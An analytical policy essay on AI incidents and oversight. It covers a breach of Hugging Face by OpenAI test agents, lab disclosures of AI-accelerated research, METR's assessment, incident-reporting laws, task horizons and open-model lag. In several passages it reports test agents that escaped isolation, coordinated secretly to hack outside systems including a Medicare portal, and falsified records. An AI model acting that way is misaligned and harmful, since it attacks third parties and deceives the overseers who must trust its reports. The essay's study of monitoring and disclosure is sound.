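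The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, according to the Associated Press, the President announced that leading technology companies had signed an accord to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no one can enforce it in court. The President had called the danger a hoax about two weeks earlier, so the accord was a considerable change. The incidents and the companies' own public appeals are likely reasons for it.

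### Mythos and the power of an announced capability

The other event behind the Kill Switch Act was a restriction on access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports the sponsors' statement that the models were so good at hacking that the Department of Commerce had used export controls to restrict them. No accident was known to be involved at the time. Mythos 5 followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in the spring.

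Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is dated 9 June, and the sponsors were citing the controls by 23 July, so the department probably acted within about six weeks. The department already had the authority to act without waiting for legislators, as the California DMV did in the Cruise case, but the DMV acted only after an injury.

The Mythos case is therefore evidence against the claim that governments respond only to harm. A capability was enough to prompt a response, at least when it was hacking, which officials already understood and feared. They might find it harder to judge a claim that a model had become very good at AI research.

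The day after the bill's introduction, Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had also done real damage by publishing malicious software. As far as the public record shows, the officials who restricted the model didn't know that it had already caused harm.

This kind of warning depends on the company publicly disclosing what its models can do. Anthropic did so, and it had commercial reasons to, since an alarming capability is also an impressive one. A company that kept such a model for its own research, as Stix and colleagues expect, would have less reason to announce it. Without an announcement, the government would have had no published capability to respond to.

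### Data centres on the ballot

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring say 56% of voters called the two together a crucial or major factor.

A voter who expects a new data centre to raise electricity prices and a voter who fears rogue agents would have given the same answer, so this result should not be read as a verdict on the Hugging Face breach. The two voters want different policies, and the first might be happy with powerful AI if the data centre were built in another state.

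Other evidence suggests that data centres had the stronger political effect. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the costs of powering them. No bill on the safety of the most powerful models had got that far. Few people have ever used Hugging Face, but they can see data centres and notice the effects on their electricity bills.

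Data centres may have created more political will than any incident, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that visible AI will teach the right lessons. Restrictions on construction could slow AI development somewhat, but they would not help anyone detect that an agent in a laboratory had taken control of an internal service.

The incidents influenced some of the winning candidates. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, had a plan that included mandatory reporting of breaches and a ban on recursive self-improvement. In the House, members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus that intends to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. The caucus has no power to demand records, but it might give legislators some of the practice they lacked in July.

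### What had become law

By the start of December 2026, none of the federal bills that followed the breach had become law. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu had joined the leadership of the incoming Democratic majority and wanted a vote before the old Congress ended. One of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was rewriting it. Australia had a taskforce and had promised AI safety legislation for 2027.

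Only 138 days had passed since Hugging Face announced the breach. The fastest of the laws that followed earlier deaths and deepfakes took almost a year, and they usually took much longer, so it is too early to say that Congress ignored the warning. The new Congress will be a better test, though it will face a president who has promised not to restrain the industry.

The measures that did take effect came from bodies that could act alone. OpenAI stopped its own training, the Commerce Department used its existing powers, and Australian officials took a portal offline. The responses to harm from deployed AI followed the same pattern.

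### Was Hugging Face a successful warning shot?

The breach was a warning shot in the sense that it made a larger danger credible to people in power and did little harm. One of the outside investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is a personal opinion, and nobody can check the forecast yet.

It is harder to establish whether the warning succeeded. Of the eight criteria for a successful warning, the breach does best on attribution. After most cyberattacks people can blame a criminal or a hostile state, but here no human had ordered the attack and the developer admitted that its agents were responsible. The news also broke suddenly, and hundreds of agents secretly working together surprised many people who had expected AI to help human hackers. The warning probably also came in time, since people could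 still shut the models down.

The breach was much less visceral, since no hospital closed and no one queued for petrol. The backlash was also mixed, because the companies concluded that defenders needed more AI. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and OpenAI gave his company special access to its models. The June draft offered part of a workable response, but it predated the breach, and there was no agreement afterwards on how to change it.

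The breach was a fairly effective warning if the goal was better defences, at least inside the companies. OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, and Anthropic found three break-ins that it would otherwise probably have missed for longer. The breach did not lead to a lasting halt to more capable AI.

People heeded the warnings only in part. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff repeatedly saw agents misbehave and restarted the tests. No new law has passed since. But companies did pause work that they badly wanted to do, a rival searched its own records, and politicians of both parties wrote bills. The breach had the most influence where people could act without first persuading an opponent.

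Hugging Face could defend itself partly because capable AI models were already widely available. This matters to those who expect society to learn from deployment, and it is the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But the warning came from a test, and ordinary use might never have produced it. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Customers could therefore have used the models for months without learning what they might do with fewer restraints.

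The incidents are evidence against the view that AI progress inside laboratories will give no warning, because unreleased models attacked outsiders and the public found out. But the public usually found out after a long delay, most of the known victims noticed nothing, and nobody outside OpenAI knew of the first signs until after the breach. The agents were also fairly clumsy, leaving credentials and messages where investigators could find them. A more capable system might not leave such evidence.

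These cases are also limited as evidence because they all involved agents that were trying to hack something or find information online, and such agents are likely to run into other people's computers. An AI system that designs better training methods has no need to access computers outside the company. If OpenAI's research model had doubled the speed of the company's research that July, Hugging Face would have received no alert.

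## What outsiders can learn about research inside laboratories

Outsiders usually learn that a laboratory's research has sped up only if someone inside tells them, because faster research doesn't set off an alarm at another company. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about eleven weeks and publish some of the findings, which is how outsiders learned in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already acknowledged that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. If progress happens mainly inside laboratories, outsiders will have to rely on such disclosures for much of what they would learn about products from customers, courts and journalists.

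### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic publishes the most direct measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

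凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each task a level of automation.

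Claude therefore measured its own contribution, using records that outsiders can't see. Although readers can dispute the scale, they can't check whether a human reviewer would have given the same tasks the same levels. It is also unclear how much faster research goes when Claude leads 26% of the work, since those tasks may be the easy ones. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Doing so would make the number far more useful, because a company that rated itself generously would stand out.

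Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. The public sees only the totals, and even Anthropic's staff rely on other AI systems to see most of what the agents do.

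OpenAI's main claim in *Research acceleration* (2026) is that it has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had chosen this goal a year earlier, and it also wrote the definition and made the measurements.

Some of the evidence shows activity more clearly than progress. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Over six months, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that an AI classifier judged successful, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half, roughly as one would expect with an intern. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably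 won't rise as fast as these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It published enough detail for readers to criticise its methods but not to repeat the analysis.

Outsiders can check part of a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Once the model is on sale, anyone can run the same public benchmarks and compare the scores. But outsiders can't test what a card reports about the company's own research. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and readers had to take this on trust. A model that the company never releases may not get a card.

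In November OpenAI published a measure that companies normally treat as a trade secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the measure records how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a fixed sample of company code kept out of its training. The measure is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability a model typically gives the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years at a score of around 0.76, even though the improvement in the score looks small.

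Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits based on measures like this one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the disclosure but points out that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that divide text into tokens differently, and no other company has published its scores.

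Sceptics can use these disclosures too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on data that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies to argue that well-known forecasts greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can complete. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released comparable detail. Both sides in this dispute need information about ordinary research work that benchmarks don't contain.

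### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outsiders have come to checking a company's account of its own research. METR used an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and judged that most of the acceleration was due to AI. It also cautioned that progress on well-specified tasks might overstate progress in general.

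The result depended on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument no longer holds once the internal models are included. In 2025, Stix and colleagues feared that outsiders would keep extrapolating from products while the real pace of progress changed, and this seems to have happened for several months of 2026.

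METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets the wording side by side. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader of the public version would not have guessed that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two, or that the company was so unsure whether the true figure was above or below it.

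In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR could hardly have shown this without access to the private version.

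Even with access, METR found the speed-up hard to explain. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months before. This is much larger than the 1.9-fold speed-up in measured progress, but they could both be true. Suppose half of the work behind a new model goes 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments, goes no faster. The whole job then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 54%, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

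Nobody has measured how much a given gain in employees' productivity speeds up a laboratory's overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If employees really were four times as productive, a doubling was still far off by Anthropic's estimate but close by Redwood's. Employees' reports of their own productivity therefore reveal little about the pace of research unless somebody also measures the results.

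METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The public has to trust METR's judgement for what it couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

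That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding estimates of the size of the speed-up, which would worry a rival without teaching its engineers much. The redactions also limited what METR could say about those estimates. Anthropic was also preparing to go public that month, so it had an unusually strong interest in how people saw its research.

### How far the public is behind

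Outsiders would benefit most from knowing how long a company uses each model before releasing it. Companies don't publish this consistently, so outsiders have to estimate it from scattered dates.

METR's assessment covers three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 was therefore at least three months old when METR published its findings on 5 November. The end of training is the best available date for the start of internal use, though staff may try an early version or wait for a safety review. The data also include a model called Unreleased 2022, which may be the model that an employee says Anthropic had in May 2022.

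OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026 and began releasing Astra on 3 September, a gap of at least 45 days. Part of that delay came from the pauses after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's perplexity figures include an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that outsiders can't tell from a model's absence from the market whether it is unfinished, unsafe or more useful in-house.

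None of these gaps exceeds the six months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal, but models now improve 1.9 times as fast, so a three-month delay hides nearly six months of progress at the earlier rate. The delay also adds to the time before anyone can download a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that comparison starts from a closed model's release, three months of internal use beforehand would extend the adaptation buffer to about seven months. Defenders can use those extra months only if someone tells them that the buffer has begun.

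### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that deals most directly with how AI developers use their own models internally. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight.

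They must also send summaries of any assessment of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A few officials receive the summaries, which the law exempts from public records requests. An official who compares successive summaries could notice a company becoming more worried. But each summary depends on what the company chose to assess, and the law doesn't require a figure for how much research AI is doing.

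SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These incidents can occur in a model that has never been on sale, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the Chinese theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* wouldn't have qualified at the time. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

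The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach could have qualified only under this category. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation and falsified some of their records during a test meant to provoke hacking, not deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to satisfy an imaginary scorer and that the falsifications were small. Either way, the public would not see the report, though from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information.

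New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including its attention to internal use, but they set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, not directly to the public. The shorter deadline helps only once a company knows what has happened, so it wouldn't have helped during the weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

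Both these laws rely on companies to report on themselves, which lets each company decide where to look. Illinois's SB 315 addresses this weakness with audits, in which an auditor can ask to see the records behind a claim. How much this reveals about internal research will depend on whether the auditor may examine unreleased models and on who reads the full findings.

In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The AI Office treats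 the reports as confidential.

The Commission can also demand documents and, if these aren't enough, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. No American state has such a broad power. But the duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. A passage in the AI Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers disagree about how this exclusion applies to a model that only writes code for its successor. The code of practice does call for companies to assess risks during development, which helps if the model will eventually be sold.

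These laws all focus on dangers and incidents, and none requires a company to tell the public if its research doubles in speed. OpenAI says that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would move towards such a requirement, but it is not law.

### Evaluators inside the building

Without such a law, outsiders get access only when a laboratory invites them, though the terms have become more generous. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already covered internal as well as external use of Claude, and drew on unredacted drafts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted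 any part of it, but did neither. For the assessment of research speed, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed employees.

Reviewers with limited access have still found faults. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not give enough evidence to show it. METR was confident partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research since the model went on sale. Reviewers would not have had this evidence, which the company's report lacked, if Anthropic had kept the model in-house.

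Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. OpenAI has promised to match this. McCandlish says the arrangement is separate from METR's study, which began earlier.

Permanent evaluators should be much harder to mislead than visitors. During its eleven weeks, METR changed its mind several times about what might limit Anthropic's progress as it received more detailed information, and the company refused a few of its requests for data. Someone who stays for a year can follow a number from month to month and notice when the company stops reporting it. But the company still decides whom to admit and could end the arrangement. METR also studied risks inside several AI companies in 2026. It takes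 no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. An organisation that depends on being invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if it resists doing so.

The main uncertainty is what evaluators will be free to publish. If they see everything and a company can redact whatever might help a competitor, a few more people will be well informed, but the public will get another set of conclusions without the evidence for them.

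### Employees who speak out

Laboratory staff already have the access that outside evaluators want. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Coxon's departure drove a surge of anxiety about existential risk. Within days the heads of several companies were calling for a slower pace. They had other reasons, including that summer's incidents, but the resignation did get attention. Giving up a good job is evidence that an insider is sincere, but it doesn't let outsiders judge whether he is right.

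A whistleblower who brings documents can supply better evidence, but legal protection is limited. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not protect an employee who sends a memo to a newspaper, which is how the public learns about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that research has sped up may not be covered either, and might struggle to describe faster research as a specific danger. The European Union's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers breaches of the AI Act and protects people who speak publicly in some circumstances, such as imminent danger.

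### What data centres don't show

Outsiders can see large data centres even when companies redact their reports. The size of the industry's data centres limits how much any company could do in secret, but it is harder to work out who uses their computing power. Another Epoch AI headline from May 2026 states that frontier laboratories don't yet use most AI compute.

Two findings from inside the companies show how little this footprint reveals about research. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration hadn't come from faster growth in training compute, so an observer who counted its chips perfectly could have missed it. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most dangerous model, in August, the share of its training hardware assigned to models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, and the total across the workloads that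 OpenAI analysed hardly changed, so an outside observer would have seen nothing unusual.

### Evidence without experience

Disclosure can change informed people's minds. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. After METR's report, many specialists shortened their forecasts. The report was a warning shot for them even though no one had been hurt and no product had failed, and it came from research they couldn't have seen a year earlier.

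It is much less clear that such a report can persuade a legislator who has no strong view. A ratio of 1.9 doesn't resemble anything in most people's lives. A voter who has watched a chatbot mislead a relative, or paid a higher electricity bill, has a reason to care that doesn't depend on trusting METR. When the most important evidence is redacted, the legislator must also choose between experts who have seen it and experts who haven't, and an opponent of regulation can always find an expert who disagrees. A dramatic resignation may briefly attract more attention than 100 pages of analysis.

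Reporting duties give institutions some practice. Officials in California will learn to read companies' summaries, ask for missing details and recognise evasive answers, and an embedded evaluator may discover which records a company ought to keep. These skills are useful and rare in government, but perhaps only a few dozen people will gain them this way. A water utility can't rehearse an attack by a model it has only read about, and no judge will decide a case about an injury that a confidential report describes as possible.

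People can get some practice in responding to AI failures from released models, even if those models are out of date, and they can learn from laboratories' disclosures how out of date the models are. A hospital that has learned to switch off this year's AI agent, and knows that laboratories already have much more capable ones, can plan for a worse failure than any it has seen. It could plan better if it could test its network against the newer model, but companies have so far given that kind of access mainly to technology firms and professional evaluators.

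## Whether institutions can act in the time available

Even if deployment alarms people and laboratories disclose a great deal, institutions may be too slow to use what they learn. For example, a hospital that hears about a much more capable AI agent can plan for it, but may need two years to replace the old computers that the agent could attack. The warning may not help if criminals get a similar agent before then.

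### The response-time condition

A warning often comes from a system that has a dangerous ability in a weak form. Some later system will have that ability in a form that can do serious harm. The warning is useful only if institutions respond before the later system arrives. Their response time runs from the incident until a measure takes effect, so it includes any period in which nobody outside the company knows what happened.

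A model's task horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that horizons double every four months and that a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force. Horizons would double 4.5 times in that period, growing about 23-fold. If the model involved in the warning shot had a one-hour horizon, the models in use when the law took effect would have a horizon of about 23 hours, or almost three working days.

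If automated research makes progress three times as fast, the law still takes 18 months, but horizons double 13.5 times in that period. Since 2^13.5 is more than 11,000, the one-hour task grows into more than five years of full-time work.

The same speed-up matters much less when the response is quick. In the three weeks California took to suspend Cruise's permits, horizons would grow by about 13% at the ordinary rate and 46% at triple that rate. Delays in disclosure take up more of the available time. In the 98 days before the public learned of the Medicare breach, horizons would grow about 1.7-fold at the ordinary rate and more than fivefold at triple that rate.

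The result depends heavily on the doubling time. A researcher from the original work on time horizons, writing for METR (2026), put their growth at about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) used a slower rate of about two doublings a year. At that rate, horizons grow eightfold during the 18 months, or 512-fold if research triples in speed. The tripling may also count some progress twice, because recent doubling times already include whatever help AI has given researchers.

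A response that comes too late for one danger can still reduce the next. Some responses, such as a pause in training, also give institutions more time. But a law that comes after a 23-fold change will probably describe systems that nobody uses any more.

### What a task horizon measures

METR estimates a model's horizon by giving it tasks that human experts have been timed on. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes the experts. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model can work by itself. The model may finish a five-hour task in minutes, or fail at a task that a person finds easy.

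Most of the tasks involve software, and the results may not carry over to other work. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. But Epoch AI's essay on jobs reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to three minutes.

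Danger doesn't grow in proportion to the time horizon. An ability may be harmless until a model can complete the last step of an attack, then suddenly become dangerous. The 50% success standard is also arbitrary, since a surgeon needs a tool that almost never fails, while a hacker who can try a hundred targets may need only one success. And the horizon doesn't measure whether a system would deceive its developer.

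METR particularly distrusts its longest measurements. According to METR (2026), the test has only about 230 tasks, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. A model that solves most of the hardest ones leaves too few failures to show where its limit lies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

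The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the uncertainty about a single model equals about 15 months of progress, almost as long as the law takes in the illustration. Horizons are therefore better evidence that AI is improving quickly than of how much time is left before any particular danger.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, bases her strategy against AI misuse on adaptation buffers. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes a buffer as a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these buffers to last a few months at most.

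Toner argues that the best model gets more expensive to build every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. She says it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. A government might manage to monitor the few companies at the frontier, but it would find it much harder to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from everyone indefinitely.

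Toner thinks a permanent attempt to stop the spread of dangerous AI would become invasive and ineffective. As a comparison, she imagines that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some bombs.

The buffer gets longer if developers delay the open release of models with dangerous abilities, or if people see those abilities coming sooner. For example, a company can run a trial to measure how much its model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. If the results show that the ability is close, defenders can start preparing before it arrives. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

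For misuse, then, the response-time condition depends on whether the buffer is as long as the time defenders need. Toner doesn't promise that it will be. If several new threats, an economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

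She also excludes the danger that an AI system itself takes control. People have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. A system that works against its developer is dangerous inside the laboratory before anyone else has copied it, so the time that copying takes gives no protection.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan how to use the time. It describes a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI companies address the first two steps. Adaptation accepts that the capability exists and has spread, and addresses the other three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial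 harm, or remedying its effects.

Suppose a terrorist group plans to use an AI agent to shut down a city's power grid. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to prosecute such groups across borders and get better at detecting intruders early. To defend the grid, its operator can use AI to find and patch flaws before the group exploits them, and share information about attacks with other operators. If the attack succeeds, the remedies include backup power for hospitals, engineers who have rehearsed restarting the grid, and compensation for people who lost money.

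A hospital can test its backup generator this month, but governments may need years to negotiate an agreement on prosecution. The generator will also work whatever model the attackers used, and after a storm. If the buffer may be short, it makes sense to begin with remedies such as backup power, even though preventing the attack would be better.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep repeating three steps: identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. As an example of acting before any harm had occurred, they cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which paid for work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws in software. But knowledge doesn't always lead to action. Societies took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the harm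 from AI is often harder to trace than the harm from cigarettes.

The first step needs information, which can come from plans for large training runs, tests before release, ordinary use, or incidents. When AI progress happens inside laboratories, ordinary use is no longer a source.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more important decisions to AI. As one remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from its position, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That requires people to notice the harm while they can still remove the system, so it fits a slow loss of control far better than a sudden one.

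### How far open models trail

The buffer ends no later than the release of a comparable open-weight model, because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

The most detailed comparison of open and closed models at hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so it can't show how the model would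 do against a well-protected company.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October there was a better open model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

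Open models lag closed ones by less in general ability. Epoch AI finds that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer published the weights a month earlier, so an estimate also depends on whether one counts back from the open model's release or from today.

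| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models up to June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |

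The tests differ too much to show whether the lag in hacking grew again after June. AISI also cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Still, every recent estimate of the lag is between three and seven months. An agency that already has the power to act can do a lot in that time, but the fastest of the laws that followed earlier harms took almost a year to apply.

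Defenders may be slower still. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, concludes that the new models have sped up the discovery of software flaws since April, but not their repair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

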